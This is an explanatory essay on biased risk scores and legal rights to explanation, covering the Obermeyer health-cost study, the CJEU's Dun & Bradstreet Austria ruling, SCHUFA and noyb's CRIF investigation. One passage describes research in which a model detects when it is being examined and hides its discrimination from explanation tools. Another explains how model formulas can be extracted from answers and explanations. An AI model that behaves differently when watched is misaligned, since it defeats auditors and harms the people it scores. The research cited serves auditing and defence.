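Access to the facts was not enough, because somebody also had to look for the bias. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports Obermeyer's later remark that the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients had all missed the problem. The usual test could not have revealed it, because it measured how well a tool predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used that measure when it evaluated ten of the most widely used tools, including this one.

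Doctors did little to correct the bias either. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have produced 26.9%.

### Why anyone would predict cost

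The manufacturer's choice of cost as the target seemed reasonable. Care management is partly meant to save money, and sicker people generally cost more. Every insurer also has clean records of what it paid, while illness is much harder to reduce to one number. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes do not lower spending overall. They prevent emergencies but increase spending on things like primary care. Even a buyer interested only in money therefore had reason to prefer avoidable costs as the target, and that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

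A count of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. The Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so a model trained on recorded illness may still underestimate their needs.

Designers make the same choice whenever they have a model predict something easy to measure instead of what its users care about. The researchers mention policing software that predicts recorded crime and hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings. The invented lender made the same mistake with its loan officers' scores.

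Checking a model's inputs for race, or for a proxy such as a postcode, can therefore miss the problem entirely. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others that advises examining the target first. A biased target will produce biased output whichever inputs the maker removes. With the right target, including race and postcode may even improve the predictions for everyone.

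Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, qualify the last point. Inputs can matter when the target is flawed, because some of them pull the prediction away from what the users want. For example, people with generous insurance might have higher spending but better health. A model trained on cost would then move them up the list, and leaving out the insurance plan would improve it. In a 2023 preprint of the study, they trained a simple and a complex model to predict cost from data released by Obermeyer's team. The simple model found more of the patients with high needs, regardless of how many places the programme had. A hospital with only billing data can therefore reduce the harm somewhat by leaving out such inputs, though changing the target would work better.

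### What the study could not settle

The detailed analysis covers only insured patients at one hospital. The manufacturer replicated the main result in a national insured population. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found the same kind of bias in models they trained on a public, nationally representative survey of medical spending, so the bias is not unique to one company's software.

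The researchers traced the bias to lower spending on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, but their data cannot show how much each possible cause contributed to that gap. The causes they list include transport problems, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They also cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

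The study does not explain any single patient's score either. A Black patient just below the enrolment line might have been there because barriers to care had kept her bills low, or because she was fairly healthy. The average of $1,801 does not show which. She could not have repeated the study herself, because it required the medical records of almost 50,000 people, which a hospital may share with approved researchers but not with a patient who has a grievance. The researchers could not publish those records, so they released an artificial dataset with similar statistical properties.

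The paper did not name the product. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment. New York's insurance and health regulators named it in a letter to UnitedHealth Group dated 25 October 2019. In the letter, quoted in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that its Impact Pro software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

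### Health rules since 2019

Two federal rules later addressed such scores. The first, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals and others that receive federal health funding. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, they must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule would have covered the cost-based score because it used age and sex, but a hospital that examined only the effect of those inputs would have missed the cause of its bias.

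The duty took effect in May 2025. The American College of Radiology noted at the time that the health department (HHS) had taken down several of its compliance resources, which left its enforcement plans unclear. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination after a court had struck out the parts on gender identity. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that the next month HHS removed disparate impact, a standard that needs no proof of intent, from its Title VI regulations. Title VI is the general ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The change matters for scores like this one because intent is hard to prove when a score excludes race and its maker had an innocent reason for predicting cost. The change did not repeal the separate rule on decision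 tools.

The second rule came closer to revealing the cause. From January 2025, makers of federally certified health-record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with it. The facts include the tool's output, its intended use and a description of its training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). If the rule had applied to the cost-based score, a hospital could have read "predicted spending" as the output and "finding patients with complex needs" as the use, and asked whether the two matched.

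In October 2026 the government withdrew the requirement, effective 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a medical AI blog, summarises the reasons. Clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, compliance was expensive, and the government regarded algorithm safety as a matter for the medical-device regulator and the Section 1557 rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some objected that the descriptions were really for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Those staff will now have to ask for the same facts in the purchase contract.

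## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people turned down by an automated system to ask the company behind it to explain the result and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, companies, regulators and courts disagreed about how much information this required. The leading case began when a woman in Vienna, whom the courts call CK, was refused a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

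The operator refused because an automated assessment had found CK not creditworthy. The assessment came from a credit bureau that now trades as Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D & B). CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the assessment. D & B went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had told her. It lost in October 2019 and the judgment became final, but CK received nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city answered that D & B had done enough.

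CK challenged the city's refusal, and the Administrative Court in Vienna put questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. The CJEU answered them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### A good score and a refusal

D & B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit standing, but the operator had concluded the opposite from the rating it received. In its referral, the Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) considered it highly likely that the information D & B gave CK was false. The CJEU allowed that D & B might instead never have given her the profile it produced for the operator.

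Even a true statement about equal weighting would have explained little. Suppose a bureau converts a person's age, sex and address into numbers from 0 to 100 and averages the three. A woman who gets 70 for age, 60 for sex and 20 for address scores 50. Her address lowered her score the most, although all three facts have equal weight. With 65 for address, she would have scored 65. To see this, she needs the numbers the bureau assigned to her as well as the weights.

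### What the court's expert said she needed

The Vienna court appointed a university professor to work out what D & B would have to hand over. The expert's minimum was:

- the facts about CK that D & B had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced her score
- the number D & B assigned to her for each fact
- the ranges within which different facts receive the same number, so that she could see, for example, at what age her number would next have changed.

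The formula had to reproduce CK's actual score from her numbers and make the conclusion about her creditworthiness understandable.

A company could still invent a formula that fits one customer. The expert therefore wanted D & B to list the other scores, at least 100, that it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's. D & B would have to document either every calculation or at least 25 chosen by the court, and explain any score that did not fit the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems.

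This list is demanding, but an ordinary scorecard could satisfy it. CK could even use the ranges to work out which changes would have helped. But nobody could write a neural network's calculation as the simple formula that the expert had in mind. The list also would not reveal why D & B gave a particular address a low number. The Vienna court had separately asked the CJEU whether CK should learn where the parameters came from.

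### What the Court of Justice decided

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Legal scholars had disputed whether the GDPR contained such a right. The word "explanation" appears in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help to interpret an EU law, but not in the article on automated decisions. The judges reasoned from the purpose of that article, which lets people give their point of view and contest a decision. People cannot do this effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

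The explanation must show CK which of her data D & B used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. The court added that a company must explain even a complicated calculation.

That last point matters most for large learned models. A legal duty cannot make a neural network readable, and the judgment does not specify what a company should do if its own engineers cannot explain a result. The company could switch to a simpler model, or keep the complex one and produce a simplified account of it afterwards, which may not be faithful.

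The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It distinguished CK's right to an explanation from her separate GDPR right to check that her personal data are correct. It did require D & B to explain how it arrived at the rating the operator actually received, and why that rating differed from the one based on "equal weighting". But the judgment does not give CK a general right to evidence she could use to test whether the explanation is true, such as the expert's 100 comparison cases.

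A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

### Which change to mention

The CJEU suggested a way to explain a score without disclosing the formula. A national court could find it enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists and lawyers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed it for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017).

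The proposal has several advantages. A refused applicant can understand such a statement and perhaps act on it. The company can produce it for any model, however complicated, by rerunning the model with altered inputs, and a rival learns very little from it. Anyone with black-box access can check it the same way.

Many such statements are true at once, so the lender can choose which one to give. The invented lender's applicant from North would have got her loan with a South postcode. Suppose another €3,000 of yearly income would also have been enough. The lender can truthfully tell her about the income and leave out the postcode. She will then try to earn more, with no reason to suspect that the postcode stands in for ethnicity. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan discuss this power to choose in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020).

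A counterfactual explanation is therefore much more useful for finding bias if someone other than the company picks the changes. A court could require companies to report the result for a different age, sex and address in every case, which would immediately reveal the postcode's effect on the lender's decisions. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade association for credit bureaus that such information could form part of an answer, but it did not specify which changes a bureau should report.

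Testing one change at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two facts is enough for a refusal, changing only one does not alter the outcome, and the results would suggest that neither fact mattered. Testing combinations solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts can be changed in 1,023 ways.

### Dividing the blame for 60 points

Engineers often use a different kind of explanation, which gives each input a share of the result. The most popular version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. If the members join one by one, the total can change as each arrives. A member's Shapley value is the average change that member makes over every possible order of arrival.

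To explain a score, the facts about an applicant take the place of the members. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and replaces the reference facts with the real ones, one at a time. If *v*(*S*) is the score when only the facts in the set *S* are the applicant's own, and there are *n* facts in all, the Shapley value of fact *i* is

Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

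where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a score drops by 60 points only if the applicant is both young and newly moved, and take an older, settled person as the reference. If we change the reference person's age first, the score stays the same, and adding the move then lowers it by 60. If we add the move first, the score drops only when we change the age. Averaging the two orders attributes a loss of 30 points to each fact. A bureau might therefore tell a young, newly moved applicant that her age and her move each lowered her score by 30 points. Her score would have been 60 points higher if she had not moved, but she would naturally conclude from this explanation that it would have been only 30 points higher.

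The same explanation also fits two quite different rules:

| Rule | Shapley value of each fact | Points regained by changing one fact | Points regained by changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 60 if young and newly moved | −30 | 60 | 60 |
| Lose 60 if young or newly moved, or both | −30 | 0 | 60 |
| Lose 30 for being young and 30 for having newly moved | −30 | 30 | 60 |

This matters to someone who suspects age discrimination. Under the first rule, an older person in her position would have lost nothing, so her age made the difference. Under the second, an older person who had just moved would have lost the same 60 points. A court that asks whether she would have got the contract but for her age needs to know which rule applies, and it cannot work that out from the Shapley values.

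The values also depend on the reference. Many tools compare an applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose a fifth of them are young, half have recently moved, and the two facts are unrelated. Under the first rule, the average loss is then 6 points among all applicants, 30 among the young and 12 among those who have moved. Youth adds 24 points to the expected loss if it comes first and 48 if it comes second, which averages 36. The move adds 6 or 30, which averages 18. Youth now seems twice as important as the move, but only because it is rarer. The rule treats the two facts identically, and changing either would restore all 60 points.

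Shapley values are still sound, because they divide a total according to a definite and reasonable principle. When a score is a simple sum of points, they show exactly how many points each fact added or removed relative to the reference. People misread them when they treat a fact's share of the result as a prediction of what would happen if something changed.

### Methods that disagree

Shapley values are one of several common methods, and the others may give different answers about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six of these methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, or whether an input had raised or lowered the score. The researchers also surveyed data scientists, who tended to settle such differences with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they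 knew best.

That may be tolerable in a company's own laboratory, but in a dispute the company has a motive to choose the method whose explanation suits it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes explanations computed after the fact a poor way to achieve the transparency that EU law is meant to secure. Without an agreed correct answer, someone who receives an explanation cannot show that the company picked a misleading one.

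A dishonest company could go further and build a model that detects when it is being examined, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed how to deceive two popular explanation tools this way. Both tools feed a model artificial inputs, which tend to look slightly unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these inputs and had the model apply a harmless rule to them, so the tools' explanations hid its discrimination against real people.

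There are also mathematical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that for sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, some explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. The proof covers methods that have two properties of Shapley values: the shares they assign add up to the whole difference from the reference, and the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. Changing the input and running the model again can do better.

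Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved a related result in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. In general, no single method of assigning importance to inputs can both point every refused applicant towards a change that would reverse the decision and give nearly identical applicants nearly identical explanations.

These theorems concern what a method can guarantee across all models of a certain kind, so they do not show that every explanation of a particular model is useless. They support the CJEU's preference for describing changes over publishing technical output, provided the company reports the relevant changes. They also strengthen the case for simple scorecards, because the rule itself can serve as the explanation.

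### Secrets shown to a judge

No judge saw the COMPAS formula in Eric Loomis's case. Under the CJEU's ruling, someone independent should at least be able to examine the material, but only if the company hands it over. Austria's Federal Administrative Court tested this in May 2025 in another consumer's case. PPC Land, a marketing news site, does not name the credit agency, but the agency's merger took place on the same day as that of the bureau in CK's case.

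The agency had denied making automated decisions and said that it had no particular score for the complainant. The proceedings showed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2 in 2016 and 2018, both meaning very good creditworthiness. The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but did not specify what was secret or submit the material, which the court had repeatedly requested. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring. The man had filed his complaint in December 2018.

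The court could decide that case without weighing any secrets, because the agency never produced them. Cases in which a company does cooperate will be harder, because a judge who receives a formula in confidence may need an expert to understand it, and the applicant cannot easily answer evidence she has not seen. The Vienna court had asked what rights CK would have in that situation. The CJEU left the matter to case-by-case weighing, which can end in full disclosure, partial disclosure or presumably none. It therefore did not resolve Grant and Wischik's doubt that a private review would satisfy a determined opponent.

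CK's dispute went back to the Vienna court, because the CJEU only interprets the law and the national court has to resolve the case (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). More than five years after CK had won a final judgment, the Vienna court still had to specify what D & B must do to comply with it.

### Who can demand an explanation

CK's right depended on an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA used to say that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. In conference slides on the case, Blasek (2025) describes the result as a gap in legal protection. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank's action "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with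 suitable safeguards permits them, or the person has explicitly consented.

The Austrian authority applied this in September 2025 to KSV1870, another credit bureau. A man had applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed his application and rejected it about a minute later, according to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. The authority found that no human had taken part. It barred KSV1870 from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent and ordered it to explain the score. The supplier's own automated check was allowed because it was necessary for a contract, but the supplier had not explained it properly either. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that brought the complaint, said the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

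In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications and answered customers' questions about the rejections with standard phrases.

The SCHUFA case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in late 2025. The woman who brought it had a score of 85.96% and had failed to get a loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA had not explained the factors and weights behind her score. According to IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce, the judges wanted SCHUFA to explain how it had treated her own data, because general information about its method was not enough. The ruling obliges the state of Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA but lets the commissioner choose how.

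Two rulings by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court on 11 June 2026 limited the right to an explanation. In one case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in 2019. A lower court thought the right applied because such companies could automatically refuse to let customers with low scores buy on account. The credit bureau objected that this would oblige it to explain any score that might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have influenced a decision. The Supreme Administrative Court agreed with the bureau (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It ruled that a person has the right only if the score played a decisive part in an actual decision that significantly affected them, and that the lower court had not established that such a decision was made.

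The other ruling concerned the economic statistics that a bureau uses to calculate scores. PPC Land reports that a consumer had asked for them, arguing that they were linked to his age and place of residence. The court held that general statistics are not personal data, even when they are used in somebody's score, though the score itself is. It expressly left open whether the bureau might have to disclose the statistics as part of an explanation. If bureaus don't have to, one could tell a young man that his age and district counted against him but withhold the default rates for young people and for residents of that district. He would need those rates to judge whether the score treats both groups fairly.

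Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the same questions in October 2026. In 2014 it had protected SCHUFA's formula and weights as trade secrets, but after the CJEU's ruling lower courts disagreed about whether that still held. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes four cases in which a court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain its scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the Federal Court wrote that when a score was decisive in a company's choice to accept or refuse a customer, SCHUFA must tell that customer what rating it gave each category of data and how much each rating counted. SCHUFA cannot avoid this duty with a general appeal to secrecy. The court sent the cases back to Dresden to establish what part each score had played.

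The judges also criticised six higher regional courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. This matters because refused customers seldom know how a bank used their score, while the bank and the bureau do. Each claimant had received a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers and does not send to banks. The judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers this score. A consumer may therefore see one score while lenders see others, much as CK did.

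Under the Austrian and German rulings, people cannot demand an explanation as a precaution. Someone who wants to know whether a bureau's model penalises her postcode before she applies for a mortgage has to wait until it has harmed her. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts", 2026) is Beata Hubrig's commentary on the German judgments.

An explanation of one person's score also cannot show how a model treats a group. Many people have to pool their answers to find that out, as 2,440 people did with the credit bureau CRIF.

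### SCHUFA's new score

While courts were hearing cases about the old scores, SCHUFA began to replace them. Blasek counts six scores for different industries, calculated from more than 250 criteria. The new score, introduced in March 2026, is the sum of points for 12 criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. One criterion is how long a person has lived at their current address. Consumers can look up their points for each criterion.

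A score that is a sum of points avoids most of the problems with Shapley values. The points for each criterion don't depend on the other criteria, so an applicant who has just moved can see exactly how many points she lost by moving. SCHUFA's change also undermines the old argument that a bureau cannot reveal its weights without ruining its business.

The objection Chouldechova raised about simple models still applies to the new score. People who have recently come to Germany necessarily have a short history at their address and bank. The points show how much this lowers their score, but not whether newcomers default more often than long-standing residents with the same score. Finding out would require repayment records for both groups. In questions to the government, printed in Bundestag (2026), critics in the German parliament also say that the new model leaves structural problems unsolved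 and that people still depend on ratings they can hardly follow.

Hubrig argues that the October judgments remain relevant even though SCHUFA is rebuilding its model. Other bureaus still use scores they don't publish, and the judgments will govern disputes about those too.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Anyone whom such a decision significantly affects, and who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations". The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

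This right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect. It also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee confirm each refusal. It is narrower in other respects. The bank or employer that uses the system must give the explanation, but it may know little about how a bureau calculated the score. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to AI systems. It is debatable whether a plain table of points counts as an AI system.

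A new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers loans. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data, even for only part of its assessment, the borrower can demand a comprehensible explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review by a human. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

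Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that would postpone the main rules on high-risk systems. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both settled on 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is not listed among the postponed provisions, but the provision that defines which systems are high-risk is, so a company could argue that the right covers no such systems until December 2027.

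Another part of the package would amend the GDPR to make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier to justify systems like the energy supplier's, though the duty to explain them would remain. The Commission has also proposed to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying the person. PPC Land reports that the EU's data protection authorities have warned against this change.

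Under the proposal that could most affect the search for bias, a company could refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Commission is thinking of people who file requests to pressure a company or to provoke a claim for damages. But a refused applicant who wants to know whether her score was discriminatory is also looking for evidence, and a company might say that her purpose is a lawsuit.

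## Rebuilding a secret credit score from its answers

In June 2025 the privacy organisation noyb asked people in Austria to help it investigate CRIF, one of the country's two major credit bureaus. CRIF can give almost every adult in Austria a score between 250 and 700. Phone companies, electricity suppliers, banks and online shops buy these scores, but CRIF keeps the formula secret. noyb wanted to collect enough scores for patterns in them to reveal how CRIF treats different groups. A rival could use the same method to copy the formula.

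### What 2,440 people received

CRIF has payment records for only about 10% of the population, according to noyb's *CRIF has a ‘score’ for almost everyone in Austria* (2025). noyb says CRIF calculates most other people's scores from age, gender and address alone. If CRIF cannot find someone in its database, it still produces a score from the details a company submits in its enquiry. noyb describes a man who had a score of 446 although CRIF said it stored no data about him. noyb also reports that, in a case about another unexplained score, Austria's data protection authority ordered CRIF to explain the result but let it keep the "concrete computer logic" secret.

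The volunteers authorised noyb to request their data under the GDPR, and CRIF answered on 26 August 2025. The answers covered 2,440 people and more than 28,000 scores that CRIF had sent to companies. noyb published the first averages a month later in *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025).

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Women | 547 |
| Men | 522 |
| Vienna | 523 |
| Graz | 519 |
| Linz | 513 |
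| Rest of Austria | 530 |

The average score also rose by about 2.6 points per year of age.

### What the averages leave open

These averages describe the people who took part, not the weights in CRIF's formula. The 25-point gap between women and men may not be the amount CRIF adds for being a woman. If the women in the sample were ten years older than the men on average, age alone would produce a gap of 26 points.

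The figure for age is just as uncertain, because age and address are correlated. Suppose a model adds 1 point per year of age and 80 points for an address in a suburb of family houses. If 10% of 25-year-olds and 90% of 65-year-olds live in such suburbs, the older group scores 104 points more on average, 40 for age and 64 for address. Anyone who looked only at age would find 2.6 points per year, as noyb did, although this model adds only 1.

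noyb's press release contains two different conclusions about which factor matters more. According to the main text, age appears to have the greatest influence. In the same release noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, said that most people's scores depend primarily on address and that age and gender seem to matter little.

In the published averages, age matters more than address. At 2.6 points per year, a 65-year-old scores 104 points more than a 25-year-old, while even Linz is only 17 points below the rest of the country. But a city's average is a poor measure of how much an address affects a score. If half the streets in a city added 50 points and the other half subtracted 50, the effects would cancel out in the average, yet a move across town could still lower someone's score by 100 points. noyb found considerable differences within cities. It had also reported that one person's score can vary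 by 150 points depending on the address given for a contract. This supports Schrems, since the person's age and gender stay the same, but it shows only how much an address can matter, not how much it usually does.

The September figures were plain averages, so they don't separate the effects. Separating them requires comparing people who differ in only one respect. noyb had asked for volunteers of similar age from the same household who differed only in gender, and its *Privacy Policy* for the project also provides for comparing participants with others of the same gender and age group.

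The 28,000 scores are also not 28,000 separate people. Each participant had more than 11 on average, so someone who often buys on account may count for more than someone who seldom does. And the participants were volunteers, who do not seem to have been a cross-section of Austria. Every regional average is 530 or lower, so the average of all the scores cannot exceed 530. With women averaging 547 and men 522, this is possible only if women received at most about a third of the scores. (The calculation assumes that noyb took all the averages from the same scores.)

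Having too many men in the sample does not by itself distort the comparison between men and women. It would be more serious if many people had volunteered because a company had rejected them. The sample would then contain too many low scores, perhaps more in some groups than in others.

Complaints are an even more selective sample. German consumer advice centres collected cases from March to May 2026 in which SCHUFA's new score was lower than the old one although the person's finances had not changed. Their federation, vzbv (2026), reports that SCHUFA did not always give concrete reasons when people asked. These cases show that such drops happen, but not how common they are, because people whose scores rose had little reason to visit an advice centre.

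### CRIF's defence and the court cases

CRIF told its business customers in a letter that its score is "highly effective" in limiting their losses and rests on scientific principles. It added that neither the data protection authority nor any court had ever objected to its scoring procedure. According to noyb, CRIF also confirmed that it has no information on income and assets.

noyb worked with a professor of financial mathematics to compare the scores with the participants' actual finances. Schrems said in June 2026 that they had found no significant correlation, as Dax (2026), in *Kreditauskunftsfirma vor Gericht*, reports. CRIF replied that its score does not describe a person's creditworthiness at all. It estimates the probability that a payment will fail, and CRIF's customers are responsible for interpreting it.

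CRIF has a point, because a person with a low income may pay every bill and a rich one may not. Comparing scores with people's finances therefore doesn't directly test how well they predict missed payments. Likewise, the difference between women's and men's scores could be accurate if women miss fewer payments than men of the same age at the same address. Testing this would require scores from before each payment was due and records of who then failed to pay. CRIF is much better placed than noyb to make that comparison, but it had not published any data validating the score when noyb began its project.

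On 9 June 2026 noyb sued for an injunction. According to Dax, the suit concerns people whom CRIF scores without any record of their past payments. noyb also opened registration for a second suit, for damages, in which it expects about €500 per person. In September it still described that suit as planned. CRIF argues that it has a legitimate interest in holding the data and does not need consent, because its score is not "decisive" for companies' decisions. If the courts agree that the score is not decisive, people may also lose their right to an explanation, which depends on the score being decisive under the Austrian ruling of June 2026.

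Austria's Supreme Court has ruled that credit bureaus may not collect personal data from address publishers that process it for marketing, according to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026). The Viennese lawyer Robert Haupt brought the cases independently of noyb. CRIF said in 2023 that it no longer used addresses from one such supplier, AZ Direct, for credit ratings, according to BIIA's *CRIF Austria says injunction action by noyb Austria is without merit*.

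The judges did not need to know how many points an address was worth to decide this. The rulings could force CRIF to stop using millions of addresses without anyone learning whether the formula treated people fairly.

The volunteers' requests did help trace where the addresses came from. noyb asked CRIF's three main suppliers for their sources. noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026) reports that two named public registers, such as those of companies and associations. AZ Direct, which had sold CRIF more than 7 million records, named a specific source for almost none of the participants.

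### How few answers reveal a formula

For someone who can choose the questions, a simple formula is easy to work out. Suppose a bureau calculates a score by adding points for age, gender and district, and a rival obtains four answers:

| Person | Score |
|---|---|
| Man, 30, district A | 480 |
| Man, 31, district A | 482 |
| Woman, 30, district A | 495 |
| Man, 30, district B | 440 |

Each year of age adds 2 points, being a woman adds 15, and living in district B subtracts 40. The rival can now calculate, without asking, that a 50-year-old woman in district B scores 480 + 40 + 15 − 40 = 495.

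In general, a linear score with *n* inputs has *n* weights and a starting value, and each answer is one equation. So *n* + 1 answers reveal it exactly, provided that none of them repeats what the others already imply. Tramèr (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this also works for logistic regression. The copyist converts the model's probability *p* back into the weighted sum:

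ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

The answer gives the left side and the question gives the inputs *x*, which leaves *n* + 1 unknowns. Solving for them produces a copy that agrees with the original on every input.

A category such as a district needs more answers, because each district has its own number of points. With 2,000 districts, solving the invented bureau's formula would take 2,002 answers. noyb had 28,000 scores but could not choose whose they were, and some districts may have had no participants. CRIF also told Dax that the score uses further data, such as "general socio-demographic characteristics", and nobody can solve for the weight of an input they don't know about.

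COMPAS posed the same difficulty. If its violence score is a logistic regression with 26 inputs, 27 suitable answers would be enough to rebuild it, but Rudin and colleagues did not have all the inputs.

An outsider can learn something about a model even from scores or decisions that nobody chose for that purpose. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who has a collection of yes-or-no decisions from a linear model and cannot ask for more. If the model refused a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old who are otherwise identical, it must also refuse a 40-year-old who differs from them only in age. The paper gives a method for finding every case whose outcome follows from the known decisions, even when the model's weights remain unknown.

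CRIF's business customers could learn much more than noyb's volunteers, who could each ask only about themselves. CRIF calculates scores even for people it cannot find, so a customer could in principle submit invented people who differ only in age or district, although its contract or data protection law might forbid this.

### What explanations give away

An explanation can provide many equations at once. If each of the 12 criteria in SCHUFA's new points score had five bands, the points table would have 60 entries. Someone who saw only total scores would need 49 totals to predict all the others (one starting value, plus four differences for each criterion). But SCHUFA shows people their points for each criterion, so one person's answer would fill in 12 entries, and five people who fell into different bands on every criterion could complete the table.

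Explanations that include gradients reveal even more. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a linear model, it is the list of weights. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) copied models that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Copying the simplest model took one answer with its gradient, compared with 784 plain answers. A copy of a small neural network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 plain answers. For larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of answers needed only about tenfold. Some explanation tools average the gradients to make them clearer, but this offered practically no protection against copying.

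A refused borrower is more likely to receive a counterfactual explanation, the kind that the CJEU suggested in CK's case. How much it gives away depends on how the lender chooses the change. Suppose a lender's secret rule is to accept anyone for whom

3 × income in thousands of euros + 4 × years at the current address

is at least 118. A woman with an income of 20 and 2 years at her address reaches only 68. If the lender reports the nearest acceptable case in straight-line distance, it will tell her 26 and 10. Her income would have to rise by 6 and her years by 8. The weights have the same ratio, 3 to 4, because the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. Putting 26 and 10 into the sum gives the threshold of 118, and she has the whole rule from one explanation.

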